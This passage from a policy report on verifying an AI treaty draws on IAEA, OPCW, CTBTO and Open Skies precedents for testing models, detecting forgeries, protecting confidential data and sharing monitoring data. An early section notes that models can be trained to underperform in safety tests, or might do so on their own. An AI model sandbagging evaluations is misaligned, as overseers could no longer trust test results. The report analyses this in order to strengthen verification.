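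### A substitute model for the testers

If the agreement requires safety tests, the company could give testers a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest taking a hash of the weights and code during the test and again during training and use. Matching hashes show that the files are identical.

An exact match is a strict standard because, as Scher and Thiergart note, developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless correction produces a new hash. They propose a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The treaty would set how much change is acceptable, since a small change to the weights can alter behaviour substantially. Testers could also repeat some of their questions on the public version and compare the answers.

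None of this helps if the right model gives misleading results. Developers can train a model to underperform in tests, and Scher and Thiergart consider whether a model might do so of its own accord. The test record would then be authentic but inaccurate. Matching hashes also can't show whether a developer has a stronger model that it never declared, which is again a problem of completeness.

### Machine-made accusations

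A hostile government could forge evidence against a rival's data centre. An IAEA official told Prospect that anyone using Google could have spotted some of the errors in the Niger papers, so a forger could have used it to avoid them. An ordinary AI model in 2026 can write a fluent official letter in French with the right minister's name, and can produce hundreds of emails or server logs that agree with one another. Consistency, which the IAEA relied on for Iran, is therefore weaker evidence than it was, unless the material demonstrably came from separate sources.

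Software that looks for signs of machine generation is unlikely to detect forgeries reliably. It flags some genuine documents and misses some fake ones, and a forger can run drafts through it until one passes. Checking evidence against records the forger has never seen should stay effective for longer. The body would already hold signed logs, chip inventories and delivery records from its own inspections, and a forged memo about a secret training run would have to be consistent with all of them. This works much better for declared sites than for undeclared ones, for which the body has few records.

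A visit is usually the best way to test evidence of an undeclared site. If a forged document describes 100,000 chips in a warehouse, inspectors can see that they are not there. If the body treats such documents only as leads, a successful forgery wastes an inspection but does not produce a false verdict.

Enough forgeries could still take up all the inspectors' time. The body could discourage this by keeping a confidential record of whether each government's past documents proved genuine, and giving low priority to governments that repeatedly submit forgeries. This would penalise the governments that passed the forgeries on, which may have been deceived themselves. IAEA officials told Prospect in 2003 that they could not determine who had forged the Niger papers.

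## Confidentiality: keeping what inspectors learn from members, leakers and hackers

An inspectorate can authenticate every log a state supplies and still harm that state if the contents reach the wrong people. Confidentiality means that only people authorized by the agreement see information about an inspected state, and that they use it only to judge compliance.

Confidentiality can fail in four ways. Suppose the verification body's inspectors hold the floor plan and workload logs of a capped data centre. The body may officially send these records to a governing board on which a rival state has a seat. An employee or a diplomat may leak them. Hackers may copy them from the body's computers. Or the body may lawfully publish a summary that a member state then uses for another purpose, such as choosing targets.

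### The rules in Vienna and The Hague

Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information it learns. The agency may not give this information to any state, organisation or person, with two main exceptions. Staff may see what they need for their safeguards work, and the Board of Governors may receive specific information about a country as far as the agency's work requires it. The agency's founding statute also forbids staff to disclose secrets they learn on the job.

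The exception for the board is large. The board has 35 member governments, including the United States, and in practice reports on Iran go to all the agency's member states, including Israel. The rules therefore allow Iran's adversaries to receive regular accounts of its nuclear programme.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much more detailed rules, in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. A state decides whether the information it supplies is confidential. Employees see only what their jobs require, and the state gets 30 days' notice before anyone new is cleared to see its files. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Photographs and plans that they need only for one plant can be kept locked up there, and files at headquarters should, where possible, not identify the plant they describe. Employees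 must keep confidential information secret indefinitely, although the secrecy agreement each of them signs expires five years after the job ends.

The OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels by how much harm disclosure would do. The last column of the table lists what an AI body might put at each level.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Chemical examples | Possible AI examples |
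|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on inspections | A country's total number of chips |
| Protected | Substantial harm | Inspection report on one plant | Inspection report on one data centre |
| Highly protected | Serious harm to national security or commercial secrecy | Site plans, samples, lists of customers | Floor plans, workload logs, training code |

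Members receive any information the convention entitles them to, however highly it is classified, and a state may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

Companies also need some protection when their own governments agree to give inspectors access to company information. In the United States, nuclear operators can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for special handling of sensitive information. They must give full reasons, and the commission weighs their competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. AI companies would probably want a similar procedure in place before a treaty took effect.

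### What happens to a leaker

If a member alleges a breach, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. During the inquiry, the director-general can suspend the suspected employee or cut off their access to files, and can discipline anyone found to have leaked. Former employees may receive a written censure, a ban on working for the organisation again, or a loss of benefits such as money from their provident fund.

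In serious cases, the director-general can waive the employee's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. This works only if a country with jurisdiction has a suitable law and is willing to use it. A leaker who goes home to the government that received the secrets is unlikely to face trial there.

The OPCW has weaker powers over states. It can require a government to explain how it handled confidential information and to name the people who received it, and the director-general can take the matter to the Executive Council, a group of member governments. The confidentiality rules provide for neither fines nor automatic loss of access to data.

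Disputes between a member and the OPCW can go to a commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a non-binding report, although two states in dispute with each other can agree beforehand to accept its ruling. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret this way could not claim its losses from the organisation.

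### Accusations between Iran and the IAEA

In the spring of 2025, Iran and the IAEA each had reason to complain about how the other handled secrets. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report of 3 September, inspectors visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May. They took several pages of a design questionnaire back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's workplace in the plant. The pages described part of the plant's interior. The agency returned them on 26 May and wrote to Iran that it regretted the oversight.

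Iran later called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors, as it had done with others in 2023. The IAEA replied that nothing in the pages compromised the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality had occurred. The OPCW would also have asked whether careless handling had created a clear risk of disclosure, which its policy counts as a violation even if nobody outside sees the material. The United States bombed Fordow on 22 June, but there is no public evidence that the pages reached Washington.

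The agency made a more serious complaint against Iran on 31 May, when it told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask. A state that knows the questions can prepare its answers and clean up the relevant sites. The agency did not explain how Iran got the documents, so they may have come from a leak, a theft or a hack.

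NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that Iran called the charge "slanderous" and said it came without proof. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the discovery dated back a few years. When a journalist asked whether the papers were Iranian files that Israel had seized, he said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. If Iran did obtain material from other governments, the leak exposed their secrets too, which would make them more reluctant to share.

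Iran mainly accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel. In June 2025, Iranian officials said their intelligence service had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* quotes unnamed sources who told an Iranian news agency that the documents showed "complete coordination" and that Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA had reached Israel.

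The first batch was published on 12 June. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), it allegedly included records of meetings between Grossi and Israel's former representative to the agency, and a request for an urgent meeting in May 2016. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025), an Israeli newspaper report, found no concrete evidence in the papers. Grossi took charge of the IAEA only in December 2019. In 2016 he was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, so a meeting with an Israeli colleague would have been ordinary diplomacy. Genuine copies of Iranian letters in Israeli files would be stronger evidence of a leak, but they would not show whether the source was the agency, another member or an Israeli hacker.

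### The strikes and the law suspending cooperation

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. The agency assessed that the strikes had affected an unfinished reactor and seven facilities containing nuclear material. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

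TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* (2025) reports that Tehran called Grossi a partner in Israel's "war of aggression", and Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) describes Iran's allegation that agency information had made the strikes possible. But Israel did not need a leak from the inspectors to find the sites. The main enrichment plants had been public knowledge for at least 15 years, and Israeli agents had taken Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The existence of these other sources does not rule out a leak.

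It is easier to show that a lawful report helped Iran's opponents politically. Governments could cite the board's finding to justify pressure on Iran, or even war, without having seen any secret information. A few days into the fighting, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. An inspectorate can correct misuse of its findings, as Grossi did, but cannot prevent that misuse.

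On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes as its reasons. Grossi had told the board on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter. The IAEA maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

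On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi answered that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material to a new location. He was right about the rules, but a declaration would have revealed the uranium's new location to an organisation to which both attackers belonged.

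Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. According to the IAEA's next quarterly report, Iran counted 11 inspections between late August and 11 November, all at undamaged sites. Inspectors still could not check Iran's uranium stockpile, which the agency estimated had included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent when the war began.

Iran then allowed slightly more access before the fighting resumed. By February 2026 it had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction, according to a Newsday article on the agency's report that month. But in a letter of 2 February, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Another war began on 28 February, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear sites. In September Iran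 again rejected routine inspections, calling them "irrational" during continuing aggression, according to the Iranian state broadcaster's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (Press TV, 2026).

### The report of November 2026

The IAEA circulated its latest report on 13 November 2026. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran said it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, particularly on its nuclear facilities, but that it remained committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed. The agency called the lack of information a proliferation concern and urged Iran to consider gradual steps.

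Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" Iranian data. The offer is good evidence that Iran's worry has a basis, because a government with a seat on the agency's board publicly offered to pay for the kind of information that inspectors hold.

The agency was most worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared it on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, and inspectors have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says diplomats believe it lies in a tunnel network targeted in 2025. The IAEA said in November 2025 that it did not know the plant's precise location. A visit would reveal that location to the agency, and perhaps to its members.

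Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated the charge of spying a week before the report. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports the accusation, and Anadolu Agency's *İran: UAEA Başkanı Grossi, düşmanımızın bir unsuru haline geldi* (2026) quotes Eslami as saying Grossi had become an obedient follower of the enemy and was passing it information. Anadolu's account mentions no evidence.

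Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, also complained that American and European pressure had led to repeated early leaks of IAEA reports to Western media, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The leaks are documented, since Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the confidential November report on the day the agency circulated it. Neither named its source, so the alleged pressure remains unproven.

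Such leaks do not require a conspiracy. If each of the 35 governments on the board had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, at least one would leak it about half the time. At 10 per cent each, a leak would be almost certain. The agency sends the reports to many more than 35 governments.

The leaks probably revealed little that would have stayed secret for long, since the board released both autumn 2025 reports eight days after their dates. But an early leak lets the leaker choose which parts the press notices first. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the collapse of the 1987 missile treaty to argue that governments harden their positions once accusations of cheating become public, so it is better to raise concerns early and in private.

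Releasing inspection findings lawfully also carries risks. The November 2025 report listed 13 undamaged declared facilities and gave the size of the uranium stockpile. Nothing public suggests that military planners used the list, and they had their own satellites. A similar list of less visible sites could help an attacker.

### Whether confidentiality is a pretext

Critics of Iran suspect that it complains about leaks in order to keep inspectors out. An article in The Jerusalem Post on the June 2025 documents argued that Tehran wanted to discredit Grossi because it expected the board to condemn Iran. The timing of Iran's complaints supports this suspicion. Iran had stopped applying the rule requiring early notice of new plants in 2021, long before the strikes. Its letter objecting to the Fordow inspectors came 11 weeks after the agency admitted the mistake. On the day of the letter, Iran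 also proposed an arrangement under which the agency would have to request each inspection of an undamaged site separately.

On the other hand, Iran opened most undamaged sites to inspectors in late 2025 and early 2026. It kept them away from the bombed facilities and the new Isfahan plant, where fresh information would help an attacker most. But a state hiding material for a bomb would close the same places, so the pattern of access fits both explanations.

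Iran's own statements suggest a third possibility, that secrecy matters to it but is not the main obstacle. In November 2026 it made an end to military threats a condition for talks, and its request about data was separate. Iran might therefore have kept the bombed sites closed even to an agency that never leaked.

The IAEA could test whether Iran's concern about leaks is sincere by offering to keep all notes and measurements from one disputed site under joint seal in Iran, and to tell members only whether the uranium was there. If Iran accepted while the threats continued, its concern would look sincere. A refusal would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because the visit itself might reveal the location to anyone watching the inspectors by satellite.

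### A car park in The Hague

Hackers don't need to recruit an insider. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. According to the Dutch government, they parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the building's wireless network. Dutch military intelligence interrupted the operation on 13 April. The government expelled the men and, in October, made the case public.

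The OPCW was then dealing with the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and with an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Dutch officials said the group also planned to travel to Switzerland, which has one of the OPCW's outside laboratories. Russia's foreign minister called the visit to The Hague a routine trip.

Russia belonged to the OPCW and already received its official reports. If the Dutch account is correct, this lawful access did not satisfy Russia, which presumably wanted the material behind the reports or advance warning of the findings. The suspected plan to go to Switzerland also shows that splitting samples among laboratories gives hackers more places to attack.

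The OPCW relied on its host country's capable counter-intelligence service, rather than any confidentiality rule, to stop the operation. An AI body would need a similar host. But a service good enough to catch foreign spies could also spy on the body, so members would have to trust the host more than they trusted one another.

### Which legal duties would have helped

| Case | Most relevant duty | Likely effect |
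|---|---|---|
| Pages from Fordow | Keep plans under lock at the site | Small. The pages already belonged at the plant, so a search at the exit would have helped more |
| Agency papers in Iran | Limit access to staff who need it | Probably useful, since fewer copies would have existed, but the route is unknown |
| Alleged sharing with Israel | Investigate every member's complaint | Could have produced a finding that others could assess |
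| Reports in the press | Members protect what they receive | Small, because nobody knows which government leaked |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Ban attacks on inspected sites | Useful only if the attackers obeyed it |
| The Hague, 2018 | Members do not spy on the body | Small, since spies expect to break such rules |

A duty to investigate leaks might have done the most for the IAEA's reputation, but the OPCW's version is flawed because its director-general personally directs any inquiry. If a member accused the director-general, as Iran accused the IAEA's Grossi, that same person would run the investigation. A dissatisfied state can ask the disputes commission to consider the case afterwards, but an AI body should send such complaints directly to outside investigators.

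### Stolen weights and a list of targets

Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* describes an AI inspectorate that would know where the biggest data centres are and check that nobody was smuggling model weights out on thumb drives. Both the knowledge and the checks would give its own staff opportunities to do harm.

Stolen weights cannot be recalled. The copies keep working even if the thief is jailed, and the thief may have passed them on before anyone notices. Punishment therefore has to deter theft in advance, and the OPCW's penalties would be too weak. A leaker with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and $300,000 in benefits to lose would face an expected penalty of $30,000, while the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran. Prison would deter more people, provided the leaker's own government was willing to prosecute.

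Reducing the number of people with access is more dependable. If each of 200 employees has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a file each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63 per cent. With 20 people it is about 10 per cent, and with five it is 2.5 per cent. The risk also accumulates, so giving 20 people access for ten years carries the same risk as giving 200 people access for one year.

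A small yearly risk of a leak may be acceptable for chip counts, but hardly for model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI verification body should therefore add a fourth classification level to the OPCW's three, for files that never leave the inspected site. Inspectors could test the weights there while the operator watches, and take away only the agreed results. Hackers who broke into the body's headquarters would then find no weights to steal, although the operator would still have to protect its own copies.

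A secret's classification should also depend on how long it stays valuable. Weights may lose most of their commercial value within a few years as better models appear, so a five-year secrecy agreement would cover much of the danger. But a floor plan can help an attacker for as long as the building stands.

The list of data centres is a different problem, because members need some version of it to know what the body is checking. Satellites already show the largest sites, but Brundage expects the top hundred to be much harder to track than the top ten. A complete list would therefore reveal most about smaller sites and any military sites a treaty covered. It would also give a planner a single file of information that would otherwise have to be collected country by country.

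Like the OPCW, the body could store inspection records under code numbers and keep the addresses in a separate system. This would slow a thief, but anyone who knew that a country had only one site with 100,000 chips could identify the site from its chip count. The body would also need to hide exact chip counts, at least from staff who did not need them to calculate compute.

Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even though the lists could help an attacker choose targets. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, despite several military crises. Both have nuclear weapons, however, so fear of retaliation may have protected the sites more than the promise did. An AI treaty could include a similar ban, but a state without a strong deterrent would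 have reason to doubt it after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites.

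## Equal access: giving every member the same data

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January, so neither has to steal the other's. A verification body could similarly give every member the same data at the same time. Under this arrangement, called equal access, no government gains by planting an employee in the body or breaking into its computers to read that data. The CTBTO, the nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna, has run a worldwide monitoring network on this principle for more than two decades.

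### How the test-ban network shares its data

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* provides for 321 stations, of which 170 measure shaking in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty puts the network under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat, but the host countries own and operate the stations.

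The stations send digitally signed readings to a data centre in Vienna. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, software produces lists of events one, four and six hours after they happen, and analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Radioactive particles can take days or weeks to drift to a station, so proof that an explosion was nuclear usually comes later. Members can obtain all of this, including the raw readings, through a secure account.

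The data centre filters out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasts, but the protocol leaves the final judgement on whether a state has tested a bomb to member states. A government that distrusts the standard filter can write its own, and the centre will run it free of charge. Critics would struggle to accuse the secretariat of a biased verdict, because it gives none and any member can redo the analysis.

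Equal access does not extend to the public. Outside researchers have to sign a CTBTO contract that forbids them from passing on the data or publishing it in raw form.

The treaty also has stricter rules for on-site inspections. The inspected state would have 48 hours to comment on a draft report and mark anything unrelated to the inspection's purpose. The director-general would remove such material where possible before sending the report to every member. All members can therefore see what sensors detect, but not necessarily everything an inspector might notice on a military base.

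### Five silent stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American analysts concluded that Russia had been testing Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Russia's Defence Ministry operated the network's seven radioactivity stations in the country. By 13 August only two were sending data, as Webb (2019) reported in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*.

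Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, posted a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive cloud. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists the predicted arrival times, which the table compares with the outages.

| Station | Stopped sending | Predicted arrival of the cloud | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Reportedly still silent in mid-October |
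| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Reportedly still silent in mid-October |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | After 20 August |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15 to 18 August | By 20 August |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | No date given | By 20 August |

Bilibino and Peleduy also began sending their missing readings, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). The evidence for the longest outages, at Dubna and Kirov, is weaker. The Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation*, published in mid-October or later, describes both as still offline but gives no source.

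Russia's explanation changed within days. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reports that Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that weapons development was outside the CTBTO's mandate. Ryabkov had a legal argument, since the treaty has never entered into force, but making it cast doubt on the earlier claim of a network fault.

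Five separate breakdowns would be an extraordinarily unlikely coincidence, according to a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress reported in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019). To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the seven stations had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in any week, five or more would fail together about once in 166,000 weeks. One shared fault could still have silenced several stations at once, but it would not easily explain why the two stations nearest the blast went quiet just as the cloud was due.

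Russia had a plausible motive to withhold the readings. The mixture of isotopes in the air can show what kind of device released them, and Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) suggests that the readings could have revealed how the missile was built. Because the accident was not a nuclear test, the treaty gave other governments no right to study the engine. But equal access would have given the readings to all 184 signatories, including the United States.

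Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, told reporters that withholding the data was pointless because the network was too dense for one country to hide an event. That was true of the explosion itself, which one seismic station and three infrasound stations recorded, but their data cannot show whether a blast was nuclear.

The remaining stations were less useful for identifying the isotopes. DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast* (2019) notes that the simulated cloud stayed almost entirely over Russia. It would have reached the nearest foreign station on its path, in Mongolia, only around 18 August, ten days after the blast. Strontium-91, one of the isotopes released, has a half-life of about ten hours. Roughly 2 per cent would have remained when the cloud reached Dubna, and practically none when it reached Mongolia.

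Russia's own weather service later published four isotopes it had measured in Severodvinsk. The isotopes confirmed that nuclear fission had occurred but, as Pollack points out, revealed little else. Russia therefore failed to hide the accident, though it may have protected the engine's design. It stayed in the network and eventually completed all 32 of its stations, according to the CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*.

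### Shared photographs under Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, let 34 countries in Europe, North America and northern Asia fly unarmed planes over one another and take photographs of limited resolution. The observed country received a copy of everything. Other members received a report and could buy the photographs, as NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* explains. Officers from the observed country were also on board, and the Russian Foreign Ministry describes joint checks of the cameras and of the software that processed the photographs.

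Members of the Open Skies treaty completed more than 1,500 flights. *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Davis, 2021) shows that they argued mostly about where planes could go. From 2010 Russia barred flights along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States responded in 2017 by limiting flights over Hawaii. Regular flights stopped in 2018 because of the dispute between Russia and Georgia.

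Members also disagreed about who benefited from the pictures. The same picture could be more useful to one member than to another. The United States, for example, could buy Russia's photographs of American power stations, but it already knew where those stations were. When Russia introduced digital cameras, some people nonetheless argued that it would gain little because every member could buy the same images, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017).

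US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised a similar concern when he announced the American withdrawal in May 2020. He said Russia appeared to be using the images to plan missile strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe (quoted in The Moscow Times, *What Is the Open Skies Treaty and Why Is US Quitting*, 2025). Russia also had reconnaissance satellites, so the flights probably added only a little to what it knew. *Turbulence in arms control*, an analysis from Finland's FIIA, argues that shared flights matter most to countries without satellites.

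After the United States left the treaty, it no longer had to admit Russian planes, but its allies could still fly over Russia and might share the images with Washington. Equal access among members could not solve this problem. According to the Arms Control Association (2020), Ryabkov argued that the treaty restricted the data to members and that America's allies would face "a conflict of obligations". Vladimir Putin said in December 2020 that NATO flights would "make everything available to our US partners".

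Russia demanded legally binding assurances by 1 January 2021, and 16 European members rejected the ultimatum but offered further talks. Russia left in December 2021, as Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The images were not its only grievance, since it had also demanded the right to fly over American bases in Europe. But an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if a leading AI power left and its allies stayed.

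### Whether equal data gives equal advantage

The case for equal access has four steps:

1. Governments infiltrate a verification body to get data they cannot obtain elsewhere.
2. If every member already has the data, nobody needs to steal it.
3. Members with the same data have the same advantage, so none gains on its rivals.
4. The inspected state therefore has no reason to fear that inspections will help a rival.

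The American eavesdropping through UNSCOM supports the first step. The second step is mostly right, but the body would still have to keep some secrets, such as the dates of surprise visits and the names of whistleblowers. Equal access also doesn't stop a government from altering or suppressing data before the body receives it.

The third step fails for several reasons, one of which is that members have different amounts to reveal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 120 large data centres, China has 50 and all other countries together have 30. If the body shares every file with every member, the United States reveals 120 sites and receives data on 80. China reveals 50 and receives data on 150, while a country with no large sites receives data on all 200 and reveals nothing.

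Members also differ in their ability to use data. The CTBTO encourages each country to set up a national data centre, but some lack the staff or equipment, so it supplies ready-made software and training. In 2022, about 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, it launched the *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* to help members use the data they were already entitled to receive. Similarly, a government with good analysts and its own satellites would learn far more from an AI data centre's power readings than one without them.

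Even experts can disagree about what the same readings mean. Meduza reports that in 2010 a group of scientists used radioactivity data to argue that North Korea had been trying to boost its bombs with nuclear fusion, and other scientists rejected the conclusion. A government without specialists would have to decide which foreign experts to believe, and would probably follow an ally.

Some data also harms its owner no matter who receives it. If the body told every member about a security flaw at the capped data centre, no member would gain an advantage over the others, but any of them could use it to break in.

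The fourth step therefore does not follow. Equal access by design gives members everything the body collects, and in the worked example of a compute cap, the inspected state refused any adequate inspection under equal access. It would sign only if its loss from full exposure were at most about 8.3 points instead of 12 (5 ÷ 0.6, the largest loss it accepts divided by the detection rate needed to deter cheating). The body would have to find data that is less valuable to rivals but still lets it detect 60 per cent of breaches.

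Sharing data would also make it harder for the body's leaders to hide a breach, so inspectors would not have to find extra breaches to make up for the ones members expected to be hidden.

### What the capped data centre could share

Equal access suits data that is useful in bulk but reveals little about any one site.

| Data | Who should receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly power use in the region | Every member | It mixes the site with homes and factories |
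| The country's total number of AI chips, rounded | Every member | It shows national capacity but not where the chips are |
| Chip exports between countries | Every member, as quarterly totals | Quarterly totals hide individual buyers |
| Exact chip count at the site | The verification body | It shows how large a model the site could train |
| Power readings by the minute, workload logs | The verification body | They can reveal release dates and customers |
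| Training code and model weights | Nobody outside the site | Any recipient could use them |
| Security flaws | The operator and whoever repairs them | Any recipient could exploit them |

Reporting power use only by region gives members this safety, but it could hide a secret site. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. A secret site with 100,000 chips would then use 140 megawatts. If the region normally draws 5,000 megawatts and varies by 200 megawatts from month to month, nobody would notice. A site with 300,000 chips would use 420 megawatts and stand out. Figures for a district that draws only 500 megawatts would expose the smaller site too, but a military planner could also use them to work out roughly where to look.

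Members can sometimes work out the size of a single data centre from national totals. If a country's total rises from 2 million chips to 2.1 million in a quarter when satellites show only one new data centre opening, every member can infer that it holds about 100,000. Rounding totals to the nearest half million would hide this, but it would also keep members from noticing if 100,000 imported chips were missing from the declaration. The body would have to compare imports with declarations itself, using the exact figures, and members would have to trust the result.

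### The Uppsala proposal

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) proposes a Global AI Monitoring Network based on the CTBTO's. It would continuously collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports and patterns in the use of cloud APIs (the connections through which customers' software uses AI models), along with telemetry (automatic readings that operators choose to send). Inspectors would visit when the network detected something unusual, when a member asked, or as part of routine checks on the largest sites.

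The proposal draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other directly. This is good evidence that states will accept remote monitoring by an international body, but the count of treaty provisions doesn't measure how well the monitoring worked.

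Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour "multilateral information sharing" but do not specify which members would see which data. Power and export totals could go to every member. API patterns could reveal a company's customers and how fast it was growing, so members should receive only broad summaries of them. Telemetry from individual sites should stay with the body.

The larger weakness is that AI training sends no signal across borders. When Russian stations stopped transmitting in 2019, foreign stations still recorded the blast. If an operator cuts off a data centre's telemetry, no sensor in a neighbouring country can measure what its chips are doing. Infrared satellites might show that the building is still hot, and the exporting country's records might show how many chips the data centre received, but neither would show what the chips were computing.

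Voluntary telemetry would make this worse, since an operator could stop sending it and give Ryabkov's answer. The treaty would need to make the readings compulsory and set a consequence for gaps. The Uppsala proposal argues that governments avoid requesting inspections of a state with a powerful protector, so unusual compute data should trigger an inspection automatically. The same rule could cover missing readings. If each of 200 sites had a 2 per cent chance every month of a harmless outage long enough to trigger an inspection, inspectors would make about four extra visits a month.

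An automatic alarm that reached every member at once would conflict with the advice of Mayhew and colleagues to raise concerns early and in private. As a compromise, the test-ban treaty lets all members see the data but also lets one member ask another for an explanation without either having to tell anyone else. The answer is due within 48 hours. An AI body could likewise give the operator 48 hours to explain before it announced a visit, provided inspectors were already on their way.

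The treaty could also count every unmonitored hour as if all the site's chips had been training one model. At the capped data centre, a ten-day gap would use up about 3 per cent of the cap and a two-month gap about 21 per cent. An honest operator could tolerate the loss from a short fault, but a long gap would reduce the training it was allowed to do, whether or not anyone could prove a motive. The CTBTO cannot use such a rule, because a nuclear test is over in an instant.

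## Collecting less: inspection that reveals only what the agreement needs

Under minimal collection, inspectors take away only what they need to decide whether a state has kept the agreement, because the verification body cannot leak data it never holds. At the capped data centre, they need to know whether any training run passed 10²⁷ operations, but they do not need the training code, the customers' names or the weights. If the body does not collect these, a disloyal employee or a hacker has less to steal, and rivals gain less from any data that members share.

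An inspector who sees less is easier to deceive. Arms inspectors have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, first by limiting where they could look and later by building instruments that keep secret information from them.

### Limiting what inspectors see

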